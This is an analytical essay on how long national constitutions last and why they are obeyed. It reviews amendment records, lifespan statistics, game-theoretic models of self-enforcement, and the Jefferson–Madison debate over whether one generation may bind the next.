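In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He thinks history often shows "early plasticity, later rigidity", and illustrates this with the American Constitution. The delegates drafted it in 116 days, and the states ratified eleven amendments in its first six years but only one in the last fifty. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls the general claim contentious.

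Amendments to the US Constitution have become less frequent. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* divides the Constitution's life into rough thirds and counts fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the last. But ten of the first eleven were adopted as a single package in 1791. Amendments also came in a burst between 1913 and 1920, after 43 years without one. *The Lost Promise of Progressive Formalism* adds that members of Congress proposed more than 1,700 amendments in that era.

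American state constitutions do not suggest that age alone makes a text rigid. Massachusetts has amended its 1780 constitution about 120 times, and Lepore mentions a nineteenth-century Missouri delegate who wanted to rewrite his state's constitution every fourteen years.

The other four countries have very different records:

- **France:** Nobody amended the 1791 constitution, which discouraged change from the start. The constitution of 1958 reversed MacAskill's pattern, with five amendments in its first 33 years and twenty between 1992 and 2024.
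- **Japan:** There have been no amendments at any age.
- **West Germany:** The Basic Law had 35 amendments by the end of 1989 and another 32 between 1990 and April 2023, a slightly faster rate.
- **South Africa:** Parliament passed seventeen amendments in the first sixteen years and one in the following decade.

Only South Africa resembles the American pattern, and party politics offers a simpler explanation than age. The ANC held two-thirds of the National Assembly on its own from 2003 until the 2009 election, and has since needed other parties' votes to pass amendments. West Germany amended its constitution most actively from 1966 to 1969, when its two largest parties governed together and passed twelve amendments. Many of France's later changes cleared the way for European treaties. Amendments seem to pass when a large enough coalition wants them, whatever the constitution's age. The amount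 of detail also matters. Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, finds that longer constitutions change more often than their amendment rules alone would predict.

Amendment counts are a poor test of MacAskill's broader claim, which is about values and institutions rather than legal texts. Article 9 of the Japanese constitution supports his claim better. Its wording has never changed, but its official meaning changed quickly at first and then held for about sixty years. By contrast, judges continue to change the meaning of the American Constitution, even though its text has become very hard to amend.

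## What the statistics on national constitutions show

Estimating how long a new constitution is likely to last takes more than a handful of famous cases. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to list every constitution of every independent country since 1789. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force in 2006, and estimated that half of all constitutions are no longer in force after 18 years.

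### What counts as a death

The list includes any document that is titled "constitution", "fundamental law" or "basic law", has the status of highest law, or creates or suspends a legislature or an executive. A constitution dies when somebody formally suspends it or replaces it. Amendment, however extensive, does not count as death.

Elkins and two colleagues call a constitutional change an amendment if politicians follow the existing constitution's rules for changing it, and a replacement if they don't. The American founders ignored those rules in 1787, so they replaced the Articles of Confederation. Applied strictly, this test would make Japan's 1947 constitution an amendment of the 1889 one, but it counts as new in the data. Their later book, as quoted in Friedman's *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, uses a looser definition that also counts a revision as a replacement if it is designated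 a new constitution.

Replacing a constitution usually changes it more than amending it does. Across 92 features of the texts, a replacement has a correlation of 0.53 with the constitution before it, while an amended text has a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier self. But South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution several times by amendment, and Afghanistan announced a new constitution in 1990 after minor changes.

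A country can also replace its constitution without changing its type of regime. Only about half of replacements take effect within three years of a marked shift towards or away from democracy. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, most of them under governments that were authoritarian throughout.

### Eight, nine, seventeen or nineteen years

Several figures for the typical lifespan are in circulation, all from successive versions of this project. In an early draft, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) gave a mean of 14.9 years and a median of 8. These seem to be calculated directly from the lifespans observed so far, because the draft mentions no correction for constitutions still in force. Without that correction, a constitution adopted five years before the count is treated as lasting five years, even if it goes on to last a century.

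Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use, corrects for this. Suppose two of four constitutions died, at ages 5 and 20, and the other two are still in force at ages 10 and 40. The plain median of the four ages is 15. Survival analysis instead calculates, at each death, the share of constitutions still under observation that died. One of the four died at 5, which leaves 75 per cent surviving. Only two were still under observation at 20, and one of them died, which halves the surviving share to 37.5 per cent. The share first falls below half at 20, so the estimated median is 20 years. The ten-year-old constitution counts as having survived ten years, with no assumption about when it will die.

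The 2007 version makes this correction. It gives a mean lifespan of 17 years, with half of constitutions ended by age 18 and 19 per cent still in force at 50. The mean does not fit the other two numbers. If the share still in force fell fairly steadily between those ages, constitutions would last about 23 years on average, even if none survived past 50. The 17 is therefore more likely a median from a fitted model.

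The conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) revises the life expectancy to 19 years, the age at which Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire. A University of Illinois page about the book also states that only half live more than nineteen years. The publisher's description has the same sentence with "nine" in place of "nineteen". This is probably a misprint, though nine is also close to the uncorrected median of 8. The best single figure for lifespan is 19 years, which is an estimate of the median.

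Constitutions' lifespans vary widely. In the 2007 estimates, constitutions last 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. About 7 per cent last less than two years. The average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since. The decline remains after adjusting for wars, coups and the other causes in the model.

### The odds of a very long life

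If every constitution faced the same risk, *r*, of ending in any given year, its chance of lasting *t* years would be (1 − *r*)^*t*. For half of them to end within 19 years, *r* would have to be about 3.6 per cent. A constitution would then have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting 79 years, as Japan's has, and about a 0.02 per cent chance, or one in 5,700, of lasting 237 years, as the American one has.

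It is unrealistic to assume that constitutions face the same risk of dying every year. If half die by age 18, a constant risk would leave 15 per cent alive at 50, whereas the 2007 estimate is 19 per cent. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's finding that the yearly risk peaks at 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age fifteen and falls to 20 per 1,000 by fifty. These rates are hard to reconcile with the book's median lifespan, because even if the risk stayed at its peak every year, the median would be 25 years. The estimated age of greatest risk also differs between versions. The 2006 draft put it in the early forties, and the 2007 draft found two peaks, at about ten and thirty-five.

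Constitutions also differ in how likely they are to end, which matters more for the odds of a very long life. If half of them had a 9 per cent risk of ending each year and the other half had a 1 per cent risk, the median lifespan would still be about 19 years, but 23 per cent would now last 79 years and nearly 5 per cent would last 237. The share of surviving constitutions that end each year would fall from 5 per cent at the start to about 1 per cent after fifty years, even though no individual constitution had become safer. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence that constitutions grow stronger with age, since the fragile ones may already have ended.

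### What shortens or lengthens a constitution's life

Elkins and colleagues think that most constitutions end because a president or other executive finds the rules inconvenient. The executive can accept the rules, have them amended or reinterpreted, or get rid of the constitution. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run for re-election, so their constitutions survived. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through their legislatures, and instead oversaw new constitutions in 1993 and 1999.

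On this theory, a constitution should live longer if people are willing to defend it and if it is easy to change. Wars and other crises should shorten its life by giving executives more reason to break the rules. The 2007 draft tests these predictions with a Weibull model, in which the yearly risk at age *t* is

*p* × λ × *t*^(*p* − 1) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

The part before "exp" is the risk that all constitutions share, which falls with age if *p* is below 1. Each *x* is a feature of the constitution or its country. An increase of one in *x* multiplies the yearly risk by exp(β), the feature's hazard ratio, so a ratio of 2 doubles the risk and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. The table compares the results with those of the 2006 draft, which used a similar model.

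| Feature | Hazard ratio, 2007 | Result in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment rules, from hardest to easiest | 0.05 | Lower risk |
| Courts or another body can review laws | 0.57 | Risk about three times as high |
| Length of the text, from shortest to longest | 0.26 | No clear effect |
| Ratified by referendum or elected convention | 1.41 at a democracy score of zero, falling by 9% with each point | No clear effect |
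| Defeat in war | 1.52 | Higher risk |
| Coup | 2.21 | No increase |

Flexibility is the only design feature that lowered the risk in both drafts. The 2006 version measured it by how often a country amended its constitution, which is a poor measure because a crisis can cause both amendments and replacements. The 2007 version instead uses the amendment rate predicted from a constitution's amendment rules, with other conditions held at their average. By this measure, a constitution with fairly easy rules has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 13 per cent for one with fairly hard rules. The draft notes that its margins of error are not adjusted for the uncertainty in that prediction, so the result is less precise than it looks.

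The American and Japanese constitutions are exceptions, but the finding is about odds, so it allows for them. A more serious doubt is that a constitution that survives because it is easy to amend may achieve little. The Latin American presidents got what they wanted by amending their constitutions, so the texts survived without the limit on presidential power.

The evidence on specificity is weaker. In 2007 the scholars found that long, detailed constitutions were more durable, although they had expected them to be brittle. The book suggests, in Friedman's summary, that people who settle details early leave fewer disputes for later, that they are reluctant to abandon a bargain that took so much work, and that a detailed text gives them a reason to keep it up to date. This fits Tsebelis's finding that longer constitutions change more often, since frequent amendment may keep them from being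 replaced.

Inclusion means how widely people took part in making a constitution. The 2006 draft found no effect of public ratification. The 2007 results associated ratification with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in dictatorships, where referendums are often a formality. The difference between democracies and dictatorships was only marginally significant. Friedman tests the three ideas on New Hampshire. Its 1776 constitution was short, had no amendment procedure, never went to a vote and lasted eight years. Voters rejected at least two drafts of its successor before approving the more detailed text of 1784, which is still in force. The comparison proves little because the framers of the 1776 constitution meant it to be temporary.

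The result for judicial review is the least stable. In the 2006 draft's estimate, judicial review roughly tripled the risk of a constitution ending, while in the 2007 draft's estimate it nearly halved that risk. Judicial review became common in recent decades, when constitutions were ending sooner anyway, and only the 2007 draft adjusts for the period. Its estimate is therefore better, but since one adjustment reversed the result, another might reverse it again.

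Statistical adjustment cannot fully rule out the possibility that stable countries write durable constitutions. The model adjusts for ethnic diversity, the age of the state, the level of democracy and energy use (a stand-in for wealth), but it has no measure of whether rival politicians trust one another. Politicians who trust one another might write flexible, detailed constitutions and also keep them. In *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) note that researchers know little about the effects of long-term conditions such as geography, and add some of these conditions to the model.

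The same problem affects claims about the benefits of long-lived constitutions. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received about $1.54 billion a year in foreign investment, compared with $0.38 billion for the rest. Elkins and colleagues rightly decline to attribute this difference to the constitutions, because investors have many other reasons to prefer the rich and peaceful countries where constitutions tend to last.

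### Constitutions written under occupation

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) examines whether constitutions written under occupation usually last as long as Japan's. It identifies 107 military occupations of formerly independent countries, only 26 of which led to a new constitution. Those 26 produced 42 constitutions, counting any written within three years of the occupiers' departure. The main occupier was the Soviet Union, the United States or France in 31 of the 42 cases.

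These constitutions have a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions. Elkins and colleagues attribute the gap to how the rules are enforced. Citizens have little reason to organise in defence of the rules while foreign troops are present, so nobody may be ready to defend them when the troops leave. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution fits this explanation well. It lasted until August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul as the last American troops were leaving.

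Other evidence in the same research makes the gap less impressive. The 2008 article reports that half of the constitutions that outlast an occupation are replaced within two years, but its own table shows a post-occupation lifespan of two years or less for only eight of 26. One of the eight, Iraq's 2005 constitution, is included only because it was new when the count ended. In the 2007 model, foreign occupation at the time of drafting makes almost no difference once the other causes are included. The 2008 table also omits West Germany, presumably because it was a new state, and including the Basic Law would have raised the average.

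The article predicted that Japan would amend its constitution within a few years and described Iraq's prospects as dim. Japan has still made no amendments, and Iraq's constitution has lasted 21 years, longer than the median constitution.

Occupiers don't usually copy their own constitution either. Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in Japan's occupation-era constitution with those in 63 constitutions from 1946 or earlier. The closest match was Japan's 1889 constitution, and the American one came sixth. In 2005 the American constitution ranked 176th out of 191 in similarity to Iraq's.

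### Who took part in the writing

*When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), by Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi, compares public participation in constitution-making with countries' later democracy scores, rather than with how long the constitution lasts. It covers 138 constitutions adopted in 118 countries between 1974 and 2011, and rates participation separately at the drafting, debating and ratifying stages. Wider participation goes with more democracy afterwards, and the drafting stage matters most. A referendum at the end does little to make up for a closed drafting process.

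Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer reach a different conclusion in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021). They study constitutions adopted between 1900 and 2015 in countries with competitive elections. In their account, liberal democracy improves when political leaders with different groups of supporters have to agree on the text, because each side wants protection in case it loses power. They attribute the improvement to this agreement rather than to direct involvement by citizens.

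The two studies cover different periods, and only the second leaves out countries without competitive elections. They may also partly describe the same thing. Eisenstadt and his co-authors treat freely elected drafters as a form of popular participation, and a freely elected assembly usually contains several parties. South Africa's process combined mass consultation with a bargain between rivals, so it would do well on either measure and cannot help decide between them.

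Alexander Hudson's *The Veil of Participation* (2021) examines whether the public's suggestions change a constitution's text. In Brazil, South Africa and Iceland, he finds that they have little effect where strong political parties control the drafting. They had more effect in Iceland, where the drafters were not party politicians and about one in ten written proposals led to some change. But Iceland's parliament never adopted the resulting constitution, even though two-thirds of voters supported it in an advisory referendum in 2012. In Brazil and South Africa, the parties that controlled the drafting were also able to get a constitution adopted.

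Hudson's results make it unlikely that participation helps democracy mainly by improving a constitution's clauses. It could still help by making people more willing to defend the constitution, as Elkins and colleagues suppose. Alternatively, countries that are already becoming more democratic may consult their citizens more.

### Whether written rights change conduct

None of the lifespan figures measure obedience. East Germany's constitution of 1949, which never constrained the ruling party, lasted nineteen years, exactly the median.

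The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have tested whether governments behave differently when the constitution protects a right. Their article *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015) finds no evidence that constitutional bans reduce torture. Because countries that adopt a ban may differ from those that don't, they used several methods to make the comparison fair. In a later study, they found that constitutional rights to education and health care do not lead governments to spend noticeably more on either.

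*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) compares six political rights across 186 countries. It finds that constitutional protection is associated with better treatment in practice for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming trade unions and political parties, but not for rights they exercise individually, such as free speech. Chilton and Versteeg argue that a union has members, money and a reason to resist when the government breaks the rule, while a person whom the police silence or beat may have no one to organise a response. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since strong unions and parties may have got these rights into the constitution.

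## Why constitutions are obeyed: the formal theory

Even a well-organised union can rarely stop a government without help from people the government has not targeted, and those people have to decide whether to take risks on someone else's behalf.

The text of a constitution cannot make officials obey it. A court can order a president to leave office, but police officers have to carry out the order, and if another body has to make the police obey, something must make that body obey too. The chain has to end with people who obey because it is in their interest. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, therefore start from the premise that a constitution must be self-enforcing to be enforced at all.

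Game theory still gives a reason to think the text matters, because a text that changes nobody's interests can change what people expect of one another. Tom Ginsburg, one of the three scholars behind the lifespan statistics, quotes an old judicial remark that the American Constitution is "not the cause, but consequence" of freedom, and thinks it may overstate the case.

### A ruler and two groups

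The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In a simple version, a ruler can take something from either of two groups, A and B. The groups decide at the same time whether to resist, and they stop him only if both do. Suppose that a group that resists loses 1, and that the ruler's victim loses 3 unless the groups stop him. The table shows the results when the ruler tries to take from A.

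| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −4, B: 0 |
| A gives in | A: −3, B: −1 | A: −3, B: 0 |

When the ruler wrongs only A, B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A knows this and gives in. A prudent ruler therefore wrongs only one group at a time. Wronging both at once would be riskier, because each group would then rather join the other in resisting and lose 1 than give in and lose 3.

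B may decide differently if it expects to face the same ruler again. Let *p* be the chance that B would be the next target and that its help now secures A's help then. If the ruler expects A to help, he will leave B alone, and B avoids the whole loss of 3. B loses 1 by helping A, so it gains overall only if 3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3. If B still had to fight off the second attack, it would save only 2, and *p* would have to exceed 1/2.

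The ruler can also bribe B. If he gives B 1 of what he takes from A, B loses 2 in total by helping A, so B will help only if *p* exceeds two thirds. If he can convince B that it will never be a target, B has no reason of this kind to help.

A constitution matters because A and B may disagree about what counts as a wrong. A gains by resisting only if it believes the chance that B will join in is more than one in three. Under a vague rule, A might put that chance at one in four and give in, even if B would have helped. A clear rule, such as a ban on taxes without parliament's consent, might raise the estimate to nine in ten. A would then resist, and a ruler who knows this has no reason to break the rule. The French constitution of 1791 failed in this respect because its grounds for deposing the king did not clearly cover what Louis was doing.

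Weingast applies the model to England. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of towns that supported the Whigs, one of the two parties in Parliament, and their Tory rivals went along with it. His brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 gave both parties the same list of what James had done wrong and what no future monarch might do. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses the English case as one of its two main examples of constitutions formed out of crises.

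Rulers can gain from such limits too. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises Douglass North and Weingast's argument that a ruler can win investors' trust by behaving well for long enough or by accepting rules that he cannot revise. Rulers seldom behaved well for long enough, because they eventually needed money too badly. Before 1688, as *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts, the English crown had often changed the terms of its loans, and lenders charged it higher interest as a result.

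The economist Roger Myerson (2008) extends the theory to a ruler's own supporters in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. Supporters will fight for a ruler only if they trust him to reward them afterwards, but once he is safe, he gains by cheating them one at a time. He can recruit more supporters by creating a court where they would hear of any betrayal and could remove him together.

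A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders. In a 2013 article, Dragu and Polborn argue that officials face a coordination problem of their own, since an official who refuses an illegal order alone may lose his job. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, each official has more reason to expect the others to refuse too. Publicizing human rights law could therefore restrain a government even if no court enforces the law.

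Laboratory experiments give the coordination theory some support. In *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2006) let the players in the role of citizens exchange nonbinding messages. Fewer leaders then tried to exploit them, even in a game played only once, where self-interest alone predicts no effect. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) had small groups play each role instead of individuals and found similar results. These experiments suggest that communication helps, but their participants did not face the risks of real resistance, such as prison.

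### Hardin's simpler view

The philosopher Russell Hardin offered a less demanding account in his essay *Why a Constitution?* (1989). Each party to a contract may gain by cheating, so a contract usually needs an enforcer. Hardin thought a constitution was more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. People follow a constitution because others do, and changing it would require everyone to switch together. They need not have agreed to it or think it the best available.

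The theory explains particularly well why losers accept a constitution. Suppose that the Constitution's opponents in New York valued the old confederation at 3, the new union at 2 and independence at 0. In 1787 they had good reason to resist. By July 1788 ten states had ratified, so the old confederation was no longer possible, and joining the union was better for them than independence.

Hardin's account explains the behavior of rulers less well, because a ruler can gain by breaking a rule that everyone else follows. Drivers have no reason to drive on the left when everyone else drives on the right, but many presidents would like a third term even if all the others stop at two. Weingast's game includes that temptation, so the ruler is deterred only if groups are willing to accept some loss to resist.

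### Keeping the stakes low

Neither account says much about a party that loses an election and has an army on its side. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, treats a self-enforcing constitution as an alternative to civil war, so every party has to prefer it to fighting. A simplified version of the comparison uses four quantities:

- *s* is the party's chance of taking power by force.
- *w* is its chance of winning the next election.
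- *D* is how much better it does in power than under its opponents, which is what theorists mean by the stakes.
- *F* is the cost of fighting.

The party accepts defeat if (*s* − *w*) × *D* < *F*. With *s* at 0.6, *w* at 0.4 and *F* at 1, it accepts defeat when the stakes, *D*, are below 5. If it has no hope of winning an election, *w* is 0 and the stakes have to be below about 1.7.

Weingast and Sonia Mittal build their theory on this kind of reasoning. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises their three conditions. A constitution must limit what governments can do, so that losing power is bearable. It must state the limits clearly enough for people to unite against a violation. It must also adapt to shocks while still doing both.

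*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Control of the federal government was then worth fairly little. The states regulated most of the economy, defined property rights and ran elections, according to *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010). Between 1790 and 1860, state and local governments spent more than $450 million on transport, while the federal government spent $60 million.

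The first serious test came in 1798, when the Federalists made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government and prosecuted editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. Weingast argues, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, that enough Federalist voters found this illegitimate to vote their own president out in 1800. If so, B came to the aid of A. But Jefferson won by only 73 electoral votes to 65, and the three-fifths clause probably gave his side more extra votes than his margin of eight. The aftermath is better evidence for the theory. Some Federalists wanted to use a tie between Jefferson and his running mate to keep him out, but the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared to call out their militias, and the Federalists gave way.

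A constitution needs more than low stakes to survive. The Articles of Confederation kept the stakes lower than the Constitution did, but failed because Congress could not respond to crises. Mittal and her co-authors stress that after a shock, there must be a new bargain that every group able to wreck the system prefers to wrecking it, and a government strong enough to carry that bargain out. They count five crises between North and South in the nineteenth century, four of which Congress settled without amending the Constitution. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* traces the failure of 1861 to the breakdown of a rule that had kept the number of free and slave states equal. The third condition can conflict with the first, because a government strong enough to handle emergencies is also more worth fighting to control.

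Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, use the theory to defend rules that frustrate majorities. They argue that every successful constitution limits the stakes, and that protecting groups that could disrupt a constitution makes it last longer. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, objects to treating all such rules alike, because some protect democracy and others distort political competition. The stakes argument also supports a distinction between such rules. Equal votes in the Senate may have been a worthwhile concession when small states could refuse to join, but small states such as Wyoming are not threatening to leave now.

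### Constitutions as insurance

In Ginsburg's insurance theory, a party drafting a constitution has a reason to want a strong court if it may soon be in opposition. Suppose the court reduces the governing party's payoff by 2, by blocking some of its plans, and spares the opposition a loss of 3. A party whose chance of winning is *w* wants the court if 3(1 − *w*) > 2*w*, that is, if *w* is below 60 per cent. Two evenly matched parties therefore both want a court if they know they are evenly matched, but neither wants one if each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning.

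In South Korea, for example, several parties negotiated a democratic constitution in 1987 without knowing which of them would win the presidency, and they created a powerful constitutional court. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within hours 190 members of parliament, including 18 from his own party, voted unanimously to lift it. The court removed him from office the following April.

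In South Africa, the theory explains the National Party's interest in a court better than it explains the ANC's. The ANC was almost certain to win in 1994, and it accepted the negotiated limits largely because its opponents still controlled the army.

*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes protection for a party's power, its policies and its leaders personally. A policy may need protection even from courts. An article on the legal review site Jotwell gives the example of labour rights in American state constitutions, which may have been meant to stop judges from striking down labour laws.

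Constitutional insurance can protect people who do not deserve it, such as the authoritarian elites studied by Albertus and Menaldo (2018), who write constitutions to shield themselves before they leave power. Under Chile's 1980 constitution, Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990 but remained commander of the army until 1998, then became a senator for life.

The insurance theory explains why parties create courts much better than it explains why winners obey them. A policyholder can sue an insurance company that refuses to pay, but a constitutional court has no higher authority to turn to when a government ignores its rulings, as happened in Zimbabwe in 2000. The insurance theory therefore needs the coordination game to explain obedience.

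### What the models leave out

It is easy to say afterwards that a constitution survived because its rules kept the stakes low. In 2015 Chicago Policy Review's *The Institutional Design of Sustainable Democracy* applied Weingast's first condition to Tunisia's new constitution and judged that almost no important group had a reason to turn against it. But in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and a year later he replaced the constitution. A defender of the theory could reasonably say that nobody could settle authoritatively whether he had broken the rules, because Tunisia's parties had never managed to appoint a constitutional court, but that explanation also came after the event.

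The models also explain little about where expectations come from. If the groups in Weingast's game meet often enough, they may always help each other or never do so, and either pattern can sustain itself. Under the Weimar constitution, a general strike defeated a military coup in March 1920. In July 1932 the chancellor removed the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and the unions decided not to strike. They may have lost confidence that others would join them. But unemployment had also made strikers easy to replace, which made resisting riskier, and we cannot tell from the model which change mattered more. Gillian Hadfield and Weingast admit in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that two decades of mostly failed attempts to build legal order in poor countries show how much theorists still do not understand.

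The most troubling objection is moral. If two groups are enough to restrain a ruler, they can protect each other while joining the ruler in exploiting a third group. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* acknowledges that the democracy that became self-enforcing again after the Civil War was for white men. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast include the compromise of 1877 among the crises that Americans solved. In that settlement the federal government stopped using troops to protect Republican governments in the South, and white southerners later took the vote from most black citizens. The arrangement was stable, as the theory holds, but the theory is meant to explain only stability.

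### Which foundings should be fragile

When a constitution is new, people have not yet seen strangers defend it. In the worked example, A resists if it thinks the chance that B will help is above one third. A rumour that lowers this estimate from 0.4 to 0.3 would stop A resisting, but the same rumour would make no difference if the estimate started at 0.9. A new constitution should therefore become safer as people see violations defeated, not simply as it ages. This cannot be tested with the lifespan statistics, which record a constitution's age but not which challenges it has survived.

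The inequality for the losing party implies that the most dangerous group is one that could fight, has little hope of winning under the rules and expects to suffer under its opponents. Louis XVI was in this position in 1792, because no election could restore his powers but foreign armies might. So were the slave states in 1860, after Lincoln had won without carrying any of them. Viljoen's followers were too in early 1994, until a promise about self-determination made defeat less frightening and an election gave them seats. A recession should do less damage to a constitution than a shock that changes who could win an election or a fight.

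Foundings that rely on one trusted person should also be fragile, because people may be coordinating on the person instead of the rules. Washington's retirement after two terms tested this, as did Mandela's after one. The departure of an occupying army is a similar test, which Afghanistan's constitution failed and Japan's and West Germany's passed. The inequality suggests one reason for the difference, which is that the Taliban had an army that could win, while no group in Japan or West Germany had one.

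## Whether founders may bind later generations

People may have good reason to obey an old constitution and still ask whether its framers had any right to bind them. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, put this question to Madison in a letter of 6 September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). He mistakenly thought that nobody had raised it before on either side of the Atlantic. According to Fernández Sarasola, the playwright Louis-Sébastien Mercier had argued in 1787 for refounding society every thirty years. *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993) calls much of the letter commonplace for its time. But Jefferson set the idea out as a proof, which makes it easier to see where one might disagree.

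### Jefferson's nineteen years

1. The earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces, without using it up. The dead have no rights over it.
2. When a man dies, his land returns to society. His heirs or creditors get it only because society's laws say so, and he has no natural right to burden it with debts after his death.
3. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so a whole generation cannot burden the next one either. Between generations there is no higher law than the law of nature, just as between independent nations.
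4. A generation's decision is valid until most of the adults who were alive when it was made have died.
5. This takes about 19 years.
6. No debt is valid for longer than that. Government deals only with persons and property, and both belong to the living, so constitutions and laws expire after 19 years too.

Jefferson got the number from a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society with that many births a year and the same pattern of mortality. It would have 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months.

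Jefferson was thinking mainly of public debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa and spent the money, on condition that France paid no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. (A 5 per cent loan would cost this much if the unpaid interest were added to the debt, since 5 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 12.6.) Most of the borrowers would be dead before the first payment, and Jefferson thought their successors would owe nothing.

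The fourth step is the weakest. On Buffon's figures, about 18,675 people come of age each year and the same number of adults die. If 60 per cent of adults supported a constitution at the start, the survivors among them would be less than half of all adults after just over three years. Jefferson reaches 19 years only by letting the majority decide for the minority as well, and he does not say what gives the majority that right.

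### Madison's reply

Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He divided a society's acts into three kinds: constitutions, laws that the legislature cannot revoke at will (such as those that commit it to repaying a loan), and ordinary laws.

Madison's best-known argument concerns the irrevocable laws. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for instance, also benefits people not yet born. But he held that later generations should not be charged more than they had received, and he admitted that few national debts would meet this condition.

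Some constitutional lawyers now apply this argument to the Constitution itself. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman describes the Constitution as one of the improvements for which the living owe a debt. Madison did not go that far in the letter, and the extension is doubtful because people can benefit from a constitution as a whole without owing obedience to every clause in it. Unlike a loan, a debt for a constitution also has no identifiable point at which it is repaid.

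Madison's objections to letting constitutions expire were practical. He argued that a government whose constitution kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if people failed to agree on a new constitution in time, there would be no government.

Jefferson had said that a power of repeal was not enough to keep the living free, because so many obstacles stand in the way of repeal. Madison replied that, for ordinary laws, the same obstacles would stand in the way of renewing a good law. Most property rights depend on legislation, so if laws expired automatically, a group that could block a vote could wipe out those rights by preventing renewal.

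Madison concluded that silence has to count as consent. The majority's right to bind the minority must rest on an agreement, originally a unanimous one, and people born later never joined it. Unless they consent by not objecting, every young adult would have to accept majority rule expressly before any vote could bind them. This is a good answer to Jefferson's fourth step, but a weaker defence of a rule that is nearly impossible to change, because people may keep quiet when they see no point in objecting.

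In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, included in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, Jefferson asked only that the constitution provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years. The old text would presumably stay in force if nobody changed it, which removes the danger of having no government. His new reason, in a passage that Monticello publishes as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to “Henry Tompkinson” (Samuel Kercheval)*, was that the founders had lacked the forty years of experience their successors now had. He thought the founders would say so themselves if they came back to life. Fourteen American states now ask their voters periodically, usually every ten or twenty years, whether to hold a constitutional convention. Voters usually decline, and the question has not caused the turmoil Madison feared.

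### Paine, Condorcet and Burke

Edmund Burke, a British politician and critic of the French Revolution, pointed out that the English Parliament had submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever" in 1689. He concluded that the English had given up any right to choose their rulers. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that voters had authorised that Parliament to settle the affairs of people then living, but nobody had authorised it to govern the unborn. He argued that it had taken that power for itself, much as James II had taken powers over the living.

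Fernández Sarasola shows that Paine never called for periodic constitutional revision, though he is often counted among its supporters. Paine thought each generation could change its constitution whenever it liked, and he suggested expiry dates only for ordinary laws, to clear away obsolete ones. He also agreed with Madison that a law has force because the living consent to it by not repealing it. In Paine's view, people cannot give even this kind of consent to a law declared unrepealable.

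Condorcet wanted constitutions to be revised at fixed dates. His 1793 draft constitution required a convention in its twentieth year, in addition to any that citizens demanded earlier. The article on future generations that France adopted that summer took up the same principle.

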